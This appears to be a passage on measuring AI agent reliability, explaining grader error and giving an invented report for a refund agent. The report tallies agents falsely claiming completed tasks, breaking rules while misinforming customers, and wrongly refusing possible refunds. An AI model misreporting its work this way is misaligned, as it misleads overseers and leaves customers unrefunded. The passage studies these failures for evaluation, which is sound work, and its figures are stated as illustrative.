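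A grader's error rate can be higher than the silent failure rate it is used to measure. Suppose 5 of 1,000 claimed successes are really failures. A grader that catches all 5 but wrongly fails 1% of the others will report about 15 silent failures, two-thirds of them false. If a grader misses half of the real failures, finding none in 300 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 2%, instead of 1%.

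The stricter checks in Rodrigues and colleagues' study changed 3.5% of the verdicts. That is more than the 3.2% silent-failure rate of their best single-agent setup, so a rate that low would have been unreliable under the earlier checks.

Li and colleagues' audit of ThinkingBox's simulated customers shows how to estimate a grader's false positives and false negatives. Two language models checked 19,390 customer messages for unsupported or contradictory claims and flagged 6.3% of them. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. Both agreed with all 60 unflagged verdicts, but one agreed with only 32 of the flagged verdicts and the other with only 30.

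If about half the flags were wrong, the true rate would be closer to 3%. But although all 60 verdicts checked on unflagged messages were correct, the error rate among such messages could still be as high as 6%. With more than 18,000 unflagged messages, that would mean over 1,000 further problems and a total rate of nearly 9%. To narrow that range, the reviewers would need to check many more unflagged messages.

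### A report for the orders task

The following report uses invented results for an agent that cancels and refunds unshipped orders. The evaluators created 600 different test accounts and ran the agent once on each. The agent had to end every run by reporting a status of "complete", "incomplete" or "unable", so nobody had to infer what it was claiming from the wording of a message.

| | Agent reports "complete" | Agent reports "incomplete" or "unable", or the run stops | Total |
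|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition true | 510 | 12 | 522 |
| Goal condition false | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Total | 528 | 72 | 600 |

The rest of the report gives the conditions of the test and the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the main rates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, prompts, tools and harness; limit of 200 steps per run; test dates |
| Goal condition | Every order unshipped at the time of the request is cancelled and fully refunded, and every other order is unchanged |
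| Grader | Code that compares all orders on the account with the payment records |
| Success rate | 522/600 = 87.0% (84.1–89.5%) |
| Silent-failure rate | 18/600 = 3.0% (1.9–4.7%) |
| Claim precision | 510/528 = 96.6% (94.7–97.8%) |
| Coverage | 528/600 = 88.0% (85.2–90.4%) |
| Silent failures by number of orders | Up to 5: 3/300 (1%); 6 to 20: 6/200 (3%); over 20: 9/100 (9%) |
| Harm from silent failures | $1,340 in missing refunds, at most $310 for one customer; 2 runs cancelled an order that should have stayed active |
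| Corrupt successes | In 9 of the 522 successes, the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer |
| Repeated attempts | 50 accounts, 10 runs each, restored between runs: at least one success on 48 (96%), all successes on 31 (62%), at least one silent failure on 8 (16%) |
| Incomplete order list, no warning | 41 silent failures in 100 runs, compared with 3 on the same accounts with a complete list |
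| Impossible refund | 7 false claims in 100 runs; on 100 matching accounts where the refund was possible, 4 wrong refusals |
| Check seven simulated days later | 6 of the 510 claimed successes undone |
| Human review of the grader | 2 failures found among 200 claimed successes; 1 success found among the 18 silent failures |
| Cost | $240 for running the agent and $360 for staff to deal with the 72 unclaimed runs, or $1.15 per success |

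Including the six successes that later came undone raises the silent-failure rate from 3.0% to 4.0%. The human review suggests that the grader missed about five failures among the 510 claimed successes and wrongly failed one run. Correcting these errors would put the rate at the end of the run at about 3.7%. Because the reviewers checked only 200 of the claimed successes, the grader could plausibly have missed as many as 18 failures, which would put that rate at 5.8%.

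The evaluation report includes harm because a rate counts a missing $5 refund the same as a missing $310 refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide the catastrophic ones. It also reports that agent rankings can change with the choice of tasks, judge and runtime, so the evaluation report records the test conditions too.

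A shop can combine the entries to estimate its own silent-failure rate. If its listing tool silently omits orders on 5% of accounts, the expected rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 41%, or about 4.9%. More than 40% of those failures would occur on those accounts, so repairing the tool might help more than switching to a better model.
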